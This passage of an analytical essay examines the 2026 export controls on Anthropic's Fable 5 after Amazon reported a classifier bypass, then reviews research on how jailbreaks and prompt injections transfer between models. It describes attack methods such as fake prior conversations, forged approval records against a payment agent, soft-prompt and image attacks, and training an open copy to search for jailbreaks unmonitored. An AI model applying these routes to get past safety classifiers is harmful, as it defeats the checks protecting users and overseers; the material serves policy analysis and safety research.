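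These critics all blamed the government. thezvi also blamed Amazon, the finder, for presenting a harmless result in an alarming way and without proper context, presumably by accident. But thezvi did not say that Amazon should have tested other companies' models before going to the White House. The other critics do not seem to have said so either, though it follows naturally from their case.

Other critics objected to the severity of the response, its legality or the way the government reached it:

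- Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, called the move "simply cartoonish". He could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.
- Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned, in the same article in Fortune (2026), that labs might become less open with the government about their models.
- Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, was among the experts who doubted how serious the finding was, according to GeekWire.
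- Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground".

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told CyberScoop that restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified but need "clear rules and consistent standards". This is close to Anthropic's appeal to equal treatment, but Warner did not say that other companies' models had the same weakness.

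### What Amazon, Anthropic and Moussouris had at stake

Amazon had a lot to lose by reporting Fable 5. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, by Herrera and Nolan's count, and according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. Anthropic also trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips. A warning that hurts the business of the company giving it is usually more believable than one from a pure rival. Amazon also had ordinary reasons to worry about cyberattacks, since it is a very large cloud provider and was one of the first companies to use Mythos. Fortune's charitable explanation is that Amazon's people were genuinely unnerved.

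But Amazon is also tied to Anthropic's main competitor. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, with $15 billion up front and the rest once certain conditions were met. Amazon's cloud business became the only outside cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which companies run teams of AI agents. Two months later, Axios reported in *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) that Amazon would host OpenAI's models too. Amazon also makes its own models, called Nova. A customer who switched from Claude to one of these products might still be paying Amazon.

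None of this shows that Amazon wanted to hurt Anthropic, and Amazon's likely losses on its investment in the company are a good reason to doubt it. Amazon may have cared more about its relations with the government. thezvi cites an anonymous source who said that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable 5, and suggests that Amazon agreed partly to win favour. The claim that the White House made this request rests on that one source and conflicts with other accounts.

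Amazon's interests cast little doubt on the finding itself, since Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 had produced the output. They matter more when considering what the report left out. Amazon had a financial stake in OpenAI's models and its own, but as far as Moussouris's account shows, it tested neither. The reason may have been innocent, such as a routine check of a newly hosted product. Still, a finder with a stake in several developers should explain why it tested only one.

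Anthropic had a plainer interest in making the finding look ordinary, because it had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public. It had also spent months telling people how dangerous Mythos was, and in 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "a jailbreak could be life or death". The Decoder notes that some observers thought Anthropic had brought the crackdown on itself. The company did not contradict itself, since an exceptionally dangerous model can still produce ordinary results in one test, but Anthropic stressed whichever fact suited it at the time.

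Anthropic also decided what its outside reviewer would see. Moussouris read one report, which Anthropic believed was the basis of the government's directive, so her verdict covers only that report. CyberScoop writes that another security researcher's claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 had also alarmed officials, and at least five other companies had called the administration.

Moussouris was well qualified. She co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. She says Anthropic did not pay her, but she had spent years arguing that export controls should exempt defensive security work, so Anthropic could have guessed roughly what she would conclude. The administration's objection to her was much weaker. Kahn reports that a source called her a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing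 on what Amazon's researchers typed or what the model produced. A few days after the shutdown, thezvi wrote that nobody seemed to have accused her of lying or getting the facts wrong. Her description of the test deserves more trust than her opinion that it was harmless, since security experts with no prior position on export controls might well differ on that.

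## The argument for acting on one company's model

The officials who imposed the controls did not accept that Anthropic's rivals had the same problem. One of them told Axios that other models were no threat to national security because they "do not surpass the bar that Mythos set". On this view, the risk from a jailbreak depends on the abilities it unlocks, so it hardly matters whether a tester can jailbreak GPT-5.5 as well. In June 2026 the administration thought only Anthropic had offered the public a model capable enough to threaten national security.

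### A bar set at Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers send risky requests to the older Opus 4.8, but any request they miss is answered with the model's full capabilities. An attacker who gets past GPT-5.5's safeguards reaches only GPT-5.5, a model officials had decided was acceptable. The same bypass could therefore do more damage with Anthropic's model than with OpenAI's.

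Anthropic supplied much of the evidence for this argument. It had kept its first Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Two days before the controls began, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dario Amodei called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat that frontier models pose to national security. He also called for mandatory testing by outsiders. Even on the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

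Officials gave another reason for the controls that did not depend on a jailbreak. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic had released Mythos in stages for a similar reason, to let defenders repair their systems first. If this was the main concern, Amazon's report prompted the controls but was not the main reason for them, and officials needed to compare the abilities of different companies' models more than their jailbreaks.

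But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the June 9 launch and that the government did not object. The model had not become more capable by June 12. Officials had changed their minds about its safeguards, so their case for acting still depends on which capabilities the bypass made available.

The argument also depends on a threshold that officials never published. Tarah Wheeler, a security expert quoted in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, called it "myopic in the extreme" to assume that no competitor had similar capabilities or would develop them.

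### How far a narrow bypass reaches

A bypass shows that the safeguards are imperfect, which Anthropic had already admitted at launch. The government could justify singling out Fable 5 only if the bypass gave access to the abilities that made Mythos exceptional.

If the researchers had submitted code with a flaw that Mythos could find but weaker models could not, Fable 5 might have found it too. Nothing in the request "fix this code" limits how subtle the flaws can be. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could find every flaw in Amazon's test, so the test could not have brought out a rarer skill.

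On the other hand, the classifiers keep working after one kind of request gets through. An attacker who has learned of a flaw still has to exploit it, combine it with others and adapt the attack to a target, and each new request gives the classifiers another chance to block the attack. Anthropic considers every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 to be minor, meaning that none reached the core harmful behaviour its classifiers are meant to block. That seems a little generous for the case in which Fable 5 wrote exploit code, even if weaker models could write the same code.

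Officials could have measured how much extra ability the bypass gave users by comparing Fable 5 with two other Anthropic models. Opus 4.8 represents the ability users have when the classifiers work, and Mythos 5 the ability they have with far fewer safeguards. Testers would ask both models, and Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, to find the same set of difficult, unpublished flaws. If Opus finds O flaws, Mythos finds M, and Fable with the technique finds F, the share of the extra ability that the bypass unlocked is (F − O) / (M − O).

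Suppose, with invented numbers, that Opus finds 10 flaws out of 100 and Mythos finds 60. If Fable finds 12 with the bypass, the bypass provides 4% of Mythos's advantage over Opus, and Anthropic is right to call it minor. If Fable finds 55, the bypass provides 90% of that advantage, and the government's alarm was justified even though the prompt looked harmless.

The testers would then repeat the exercise with tasks that require working attacks, since finding a flaw is only part of a hacker's job. They should also record how much skilled human work each success took. It would be especially worrying if the same technique worked in chemistry or biology, because Fable 5 has classifiers for those subjects too. Neither the government nor Anthropic has published such results.

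### The reported NSA confirmation

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported, citing administration officials, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. This goes well beyond what Katie Moussouris described after reading Amazon's report. If five other companies reproduced such a result, the government's case was much stronger than its critics knew, but none of them has published its findings. Anthropic understood on June 12 that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

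David Sacks made a similar claim on X. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He also said that this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). His account was second-hand and included no test results.

Anonymous sources say the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed the bypass, but their accounts differ on what it confirmed. According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a White House official told Politico that officials had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". WIRED reported a broader finding, according to AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, that users could disable Fable 5's guardrails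 and reach restricted abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

Politico's version is plausible but settles little, because Anthropic never denied that Amazon's technique worked. WIRED's version would have met almost any reasonable standard for a serious jailbreak. However, eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* places the NSA's conclusion before the controls, which came about a day after Andy Jassy's call. That is enough time to confirm that a prompt works, but very little for a careful test in three fields.

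The way the dispute ended also counts against the broader version. The only repair Anthropic has described is a classifier aimed at Amazon's code-fixing technique, and it would do nothing about chemistry or biology. If the NSA still believed that users could unlock those subjects, the government would have had little reason to let Fable 5 return. Anthropic may have made other, unannounced changes, though, since officials rejected its first fix.

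WIRED also reported that officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. They eventually accepted much less. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that there is never a permanent, foolproof fix.

### "Lack of seriousness"

Many officials seem to have been as angry about Anthropic's reaction as about the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for Trump's June executive order on AI. According to The Decoder, officials also complained that Anthropic launched the model before the government had set up the clearinghouse that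 could have approved the release.

The complaint is a reasonable argument for treating two companies differently even when their products share a flaw. If one company agrees to fix it and the other refuses, an official can leave the first alone and order the second to act. A dismissive company is also likely to leave the flaw open longer. Sacks's account, in which Amodei would neither fix the bypass nor withdraw the model, fits this argument well, although Anthropic denies refusing to fix anything.

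The other evidence is mixed. Officials told Politico that Anthropic first said Amodei was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. The company called this "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic said that he was on the phone with senior officials within an hour and 15 minutes. The Executive Brief says that he joined three calls, asked for more time and information, and did not commit to withdrawing the model. Asking for evidence before withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people can use is not obviously dismissive, particularly with a 90-minute deadline. The accounts of that Friday do not mention officials asking a rival to fix or withdraw anything, so they offer no other company's response to compare with Anthropic's.

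Some critics suspected that a grudge was behind the export controls. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the two fell out over military uses of Claude. Sacks said that this dispute had nothing to do with the controls, but Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Hegseth's comment makes Sacks's denial less convincing, but it does not show why the Commerce Department acted. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, is very critical of the administration but concedes that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

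### The cost of testing rivals first

Amazon's defenders could also argue that someone who finds an urgent problem should not have to test every other company's models before reporting it. A proper comparison might take weeks, because testers would have to adapt the technique to each product and check the results. Meanwhile, anyone else who had found the bypass could use it on Fable 5. Jassy raised the problem with officials two days after the model's release, and that speed would have been very valuable if Fable 5 had been producing Mythos-level attacks.

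This is a good argument against requiring a full comparison, but trying the same request on GPT-5.5 might have taken Amazon's researchers only an afternoon. They could also have sent the warning first, with a note that they had tested only Anthropic's models, and added the comparison later.

Urgency also became a weaker excuse as the days passed. It can explain why officials asked for a pause on June 12 without knowing how rival products behaved, but they had ample time to find out before the controls on Fable 5 ended on June 30.

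### Export law and a hosted model

The government's choice of legal tool partly explains why only one company was affected. An "is-informed" letter binds only the company that receives it, whereas a control list binds every company that has a given type of technology. A Biden administration rule would have put model weights on such a list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review. The department could still have sent letters to several companies.

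The government's authority to write to Anthropic depended on what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal basis plausible and examines three things the export could have been.

The weights are the easiest part of the model to treat as controlled technology, but users of a hosted model never receive them. Controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

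The rules might cover the model's answers too, since they apply to information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. But the department's letter named the two models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

The most doubtful use of export controls is to restrict access to the running model. They have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The letter that partly restored Mythos 5 in late June did little to settle the deeper questions about using export controls this way, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*.

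Harvard Law Review also points out that the regulation cited in the letter deals with military intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. The Commerce Department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the department's own guidance does not treat merely potential access to technology as a release. The rules on releases to foreign nationals also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

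A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court in Washington on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

The legal argument also depends on the strength of the safeguards. Rozenshtein reasons that if the classifiers reliably stopped dangerous answers, the government would struggle to justify banning all foreign access. The government had to show that the classifiers were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

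### Whether later models met the same rule

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best test of whether officials would apply their standard to another company. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI's announcement mentioned no jailbreak, so officials seem to have acted because of what the model could do, as the capability argument implies they should.

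This supports the government's case, but only to a degree. OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order backed by penalties after its model was in use. OpenAI may have been more willing to agree. It had also just seen what happened to a company that did not, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration. On June 15 Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities, so officials may have widened their approach only after critics complained about singling out Anthropic.

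Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was deciding which organisations could use both companies' newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One person said that a new government clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of approving access. A White House official said that the process was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release their models.

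There is much less evidence about Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. The Center for American Progress names Google DeepMind as one of the three leading American developers and says that Meta is also building frontier models, but it describes government restrictions only on Anthropic and OpenAI. The other companies may have had no model above the Mythos bar that summer, or officials may have reviewed their models quietly. In July, FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leaving those models on sale would fit the government's rule only if both were below the bar.

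A public rule would let outsiders check whether the administration applies the same standard to every company. Trump's executive order directed a group led by the NSA to design the framework for giving the government early access to models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Officials reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in mid-October that the framework was still secret and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The record up to then shows that the administration acted on its concern about capability with two companies, by different means, but not whether it applied the same standard to the rest.

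A rule that treated every American developer alike would still leave out some of their competitors. On July 17 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the controls on Anthropic a month earlier, called Kimi K3 "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the AI race by slowing itself with rules that other countries would ignore.

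## Whether a jailbreak found on one model works on another

Jailbreaks often work on models other than the one they were built for, but the success rate depends heavily on the target. In the most direct test of 2026, researchers replayed the same 40 jailbreaks on five closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. They got seriously harmful answers from GPT-4o mini 90% of the time and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 15% of the time. Someone who has jailbroken one company's model therefore can't assume that a rival's model is either vulnerable or safe.

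### Replaying attacks on closed models

The 40 jailbreaks come from *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which describes a program that writes a fake earlier conversation and puts the harmful request at the end. The researchers let the program refine its attacks against gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They kept 40 attacks that had scored 5 out of 5 for harmfulness and sent them word for word to the closed models. On this scale, 0 means a full refusal or a safe answer, and 4 means nearly complete instructions.

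| Model | Developer | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 | Scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 36 of 40 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 28 of 40 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 28 of 40 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 7 of 40 | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 6 of 40 | 2 | 25 |

With only forty attacks, the true rate could be from about 9% to 32% for Opus 4.7 and from about 55% to 82% for GPT-5. Those ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The paper credits Anthropic's safety training, but an attack sent through a company's own service also has to get past any classifiers running there, and the test can't separate the effect of training from that of classifiers. The grader was gpt-oss-120b itself. All five target models now have successors.

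Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, also found a Claude model harder to break than its OpenAI and Google rivals, with a different kind of attack. They built their prompts on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On average the prompts worked 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a selection of open-weight models the rates ranged from 41% to 61%.

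Whether a jailbreak transfers depends at least as much on the attack method as on the target model. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several methods using the same source model, Qwen3-8B, and the same two closed targets. Prompts from a well-known 2023 method worked 2.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while prompts from the paper's own method worked 64.0% and 71.3% of the time. Researchers have an incentive to make older methods look weak next to their own, but that alone is unlikely to explain a roughly thirtyfold gap.

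Some attacks hardly transfer. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) took attacks from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI payment agent into sending money to a forbidden recipient, and replayed them on 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Of the 2,809 attacks from levels where the rules allowed some recipients and banned others, only 73 beat any model when he replayed the whole conversation. Of those, 33 beat exactly one model, 28 beat two, and none beat more than five. Misdirecting a payment is a different task from extracting weapons instructions. Uchibeke's company also develops the payment check that his paper recommends.

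In his data, how widely a jailbreak transfers also depends on whether testers count prompts or techniques. In 103 of the attempts, the attacker forged a record that the recipient had already passed a check. That technique worked on seven of the 14 models, although no single attempt worked on more than five. This fits the view of Timm and colleagues that a jailbreak's technique carries over better than its exact wording.

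### What counts as a success

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) formally defines transfer. A prompt *p* transfers from an original model to a new one if both models' responses to *p* are harmful under a criterion *c*. The results depend a great deal on the choice of *c*.

The measured rate at which jailbreaks transfer between models depends on what counts as a success. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an automated search to build jailbreaks for four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, and tried each set on the other generations. The first version of the paper counted any answer other than a refusal as a success. In November he published a revision that also required the answer to be harmful, and the transfer rates fell to between 1.4% and 7.9%. The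 old criterion had overstated harmful transfer by 6 to 16 times because many of the answers were relevant but harmless.

Even the stricter figures are uncertain. When Mitra had a larger model recheck 46 responses that his grader had labelled harmful, it gave only 34 of them the same label. Still, attacks built on Gemma 3, the most vulnerable generation, worked on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, which is a reason not to assume that one developer's models all share the same jailbreaks.

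### Strength and similarity

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to predict transfer. It covers 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model responded ten times to each of 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of about two million responses. GPT-4o mini graded each response from 0 to 1 for how convincing and specific it was, with 0 for a refusal.

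If the ten grades for one prompt on one model are s₁ to s₁₀, the paper's two measures are:

- strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10
- success = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

Suppose a model refuses eight times and gives answers graded 0.6 and 0.9 the other two times. The jailbreak's strength is 0.15, which is what a user can expect from one attempt, and its success is 0.9, which is the best an attacker can get from ten. The two often differ a lot. For nearly one prompt in five, the grades ranged from 0 to 1 across the ten responses, and for about a quarter they varied by at least 0.75. A tester who collected one response per prompt could easily judge the same jailbreak a failure in one test and a success in the next.

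The second factor is how similar the two models are. A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called representations. Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded its representation of the end of each prompt, about 80% of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 others with the closest representations, called its nearest neighbours. Two models count as similar if a prompt tends to have the same neighbours in both.

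In a small example with four prompts, each model links each prompt to its nearest neighbour, giving four links per model. In model A, the pancake recipe and the soup recipe are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the bicycle repair and the Python question. Model B differs only in that the bicycle repair's nearest neighbour is the soup recipe. The models share three of the five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

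The researchers rarely saw a similarity above 0.5 between real models. A score of 0.5 is still very high, because two models with unrelated neighbours would score about 0.005 by chance. The researchers used harmless prompts so that the measure would not simply reflect which requests each model refuses.

The researchers then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts whether it succeeds on another (the target), counting a score of at least 0.5 as success. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect prediction.

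Across all 380 pairings of source and target, highly similar models never had a low transfer score, while dissimilar models sometimes had a high score and sometimes a low one. High similarity is therefore a useful warning that jailbreaks may transfer, but low similarity doesn't show that two models are safe from each other's jailbreaks. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

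AUROC measures how well the source ranks the prompts, not how many of them work on the target, so this result doesn't establish the paper's claim that similar models never show weak transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, and those ten were also the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be close to 1 although almost nothing transferred. A company whose model resembles a rival's should take the strongest jailbreaks on the rival's model seriously, but the study doesn't show what share of them will succeed.

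### Making two models more alike

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have another cause, such as two companies using the same safety data. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity themselves by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family. They used the teacher's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless, and added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to keep it from losing its safety training.

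In the largest of three such experiments, the student was Qwen2.5-14B and the teacher was Gemma 2 27B. Their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models went from sharing about 44% of their neighbours to about 59%. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the change came early in a single pass through the training data.

After the training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. The researchers measured this by averaging success scores on the teacher for prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a cut-off. Transfer improved at every cut-off they tried, from 0.5 to 0.9. It also improved for new attacks that they optimised on the trained student.

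This is much better evidence than the correlation, though it comes from only three pairs with one training recipe each. Imitation changes how a student answers as well as how it represents prompts, so the experiment doesn't prove that the change in representations made jailbreaks transfer better. The cause may not matter to an attacker, who could collect ordinary answers from a closed model, train an open-weight copy on them and search for jailbreaks on the copy, where no company is monitoring the attempts. Angell and colleagues tested this approach only with open-weight teachers.

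Angell and colleagues' results are hard to apply directly to Claude or GPT. The models they studied had no separate safety classifiers, whereas the commercial products do, and two companies with very similar models may have trained quite different classifiers. Angell and colleagues recommend such external safeguards because they don't depend on the model's own representations. The similarity measure also needs a model's internal numbers, which only the developer of a closed model can see. Anthropic and OpenAI could compare their models this way if they cooperated, but an outsider who found a jailbreak could not.

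Outsiders can use a model's family instead, but it is only a rough guide to whether a jailbreak will transfer. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an attacking model trained against a small Qwen model succeeded 64% of the time against a much larger Qwen and only 43% to 45% of the time against models from OpenAI and Meta, as the similarity theory would predict. But in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, attacks built with Qwen succeeded 56% of the time against Yi-6B, a Chinese model from a different developer, and 42% of the time against a smaller Qwen of the same generation. Mitra's results for Gemma also count against relying on family.

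### Attacks that beat a well-defended model

Angell and colleagues found that stronger jailbreaks transfer better, but this may not hold for attacks tuned to one model. Wu and colleagues searched for jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B in two ways. One search looked for prompts that worked as reliably as possible, and the other looked for prompts where a slight change could switch the model between refusing and complying. The first kind worked more often on Qwen2.5-14B, by 64.5% to 58.0% in one comparison, but the second kind transferred better to every target model. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second kind worked 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the first.

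Wu and colleagues did not test why, but a likely reason is that searching for the strongest possible jailbreak on one model exploits quirks that other models lack. Angell and colleagues mostly used a fixed collection of strategies, so a prompt that scored highly on one of their models probably did so because its strategy works on models in general.

To predict whether a jailbreak will work on another model, it seems more useful to know how well defended the original model is than how strong the attack is. The clearest evidence comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a contest with 464 participants and then replayed 2,679 of the winning attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus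 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weakly defended models.

*ContextualJailbreak* shows much the same pattern for jailbreaks. Attacks built on gpt-oss-120b, the hardest of its four open-weight models to break, worked 46% to 72% of the time on the other three. Attacks built on those three worked on gpt-oss-120b only 2% to 24% of the time. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because attacks built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model mostly failed on the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model.

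The contest figures have several limitations. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and participants who found something that worked on one model could adapt it for the next. An attack listed under Opus 4.5 may therefore have been developed first on a weaker model. Some attacks also failed when the researchers replayed them on the same model they had originally worked on, so some of the apparent failure to transfer is due to randomness.

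If the pattern holds, someone who breaks one of the best-defended models has good reason to suspect that the others are vulnerable too. Breaking a weak model would be little evidence about the strong ones. Amazon's report on Fable 5 isn't a neat example of the first case, because the request that Fable 5 blocked was an ordinary code review, which other companies' models may well have allowed without any jailbreak.

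Poor transfer can also be temporary, because a few successes on a new target can be enough for an attacker to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacking model trained to inject prompts into GPT-5.6 Terra. Without further training, it succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the same family, 2.9% of the time with one attempt and 7.3% with ten, which the researchers call weak. But its success rate against Terra with ten attempts was only 6.1% at the start of training, and training raised it to 45.0%. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training on Sol.

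### Why text carries over better than numbers

The attacks described so far all reach the target model as ordinary input, mostly text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) calls these data-space attacks because they change the data the model receives. Representation-space attacks directly change the numbers inside the model. The paper argues that data-space attacks can carry over to another model, while representation-space attacks usually can't unless the two models arrange their internal numbers in nearly the same way.

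Their argument starts from two tiny models that give identical outputs. Model A represents each input as two numbers and outputs the first. Model B stores the same two numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally, so an attack through the input transfers perfectly. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first internal number of each model, A's output rises by 1 while B's stays the same, because B ignores its first number.

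The general version replaces the swap with an arbitrary rotation. A's output is *w*·φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is the list of internal numbers for input *x* and *w* gives the weight of each. An internal change δ shifts A's output by *w*·δ. If B's representation is the same except for a rotation *Q*, the same change shifts B's output by *w*·(*Q*δ). If the rotation is random, this shift is as likely to move B's output away from the attacker's goal as towards it. When the attacker has chosen the best δ for A, the size of its effect on B is typically about √(2/(π*H*)) of its effect on A, where *H* is the number of internal numbers. With *H* = 4,096, as in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, that is about 1.2%.

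Gupta and colleagues then tested real language models. They optimised "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed straight into a model in place of words. Those that broke one model mostly did nothing to independently developed models. They did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama model that the researchers had trained a little further on different data. The internal numbers of those versions lined up almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.)

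This does not necessarily conflict with Angell and colleagues, who say that even text jailbreaks depend on shared representations, because the two papers measure similarity differently. Rotating all of a model's representations doesn't change which ones are nearest neighbours, so two models that differ only by a rotation would score a perfect 1 on the neighbour measure. Text jailbreaks may need only this looser kind of similarity, in which the same inputs resemble each other in both models.

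The theory explains why a text jailbreak can transfer, but not whether it will. The proof assumes two models that behave identically, but rival companies' models differ in what they refuse, which is the behaviour a jailbreak targets. In one of Gupta and colleagues' own experiments, a single text attack worked from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues' attacks also started as internal numbers and had to be converted to text before anyone could send them to Claude or GPT. The conversion alone cut their average success rate from 37.1% to 30.3%.

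### The results of 2023 and 2024

The 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues gave text jailbreaks their reputation for transferring between models. It used an automated search on open-weight models to find strings of characters that made refusal less likely when added to a harmful request. According to Cai and colleagues, prompts made this way on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, worked more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and the first Claude. Gupta and colleagues cite a much lower figure, around 24%, for an attack built on Vicuna and tried on several closed models. The difference may come from the number of source models and how each figure counts success. In the 2026 comparison, the same method succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

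Doubts about how widely such attacks transfer had already appeared in 2024. Angell and colleagues cite *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, by Meade, Patel and Reddy, as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models with heavy safety training. Two other groups, led by Schaeffer and by Rando, tried to jailbreak models that accept images by making tiny changes to an image. Both found that the altered images jailbroke the models they were made for and seemingly no others, even when the researchers had optimised an image against eight models at once.

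Gupta and colleagues think image jailbreaks failed to transfer because many of these models use a separately trained component to convert the picture into numbers for the language model, and each model's component does this differently. The picture looks like ordinary input, but the attacker is in effect working on internal numbers. When Gupta and colleagues optimised an attack on the numbers this component produces, it did transfer.

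The failure of image jailbreaks to transfer between models may not last either. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that images built using an open-weight model can get past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its search for these images also uses a rough estimate of what other models would refuse, which steers the search away from images that work on only one model.

### How many failures it takes to clear a model

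If a finder tries a jailbreak ten times on company B's model and it fails every time, that is only weak evidence that B has nothing to worry about.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

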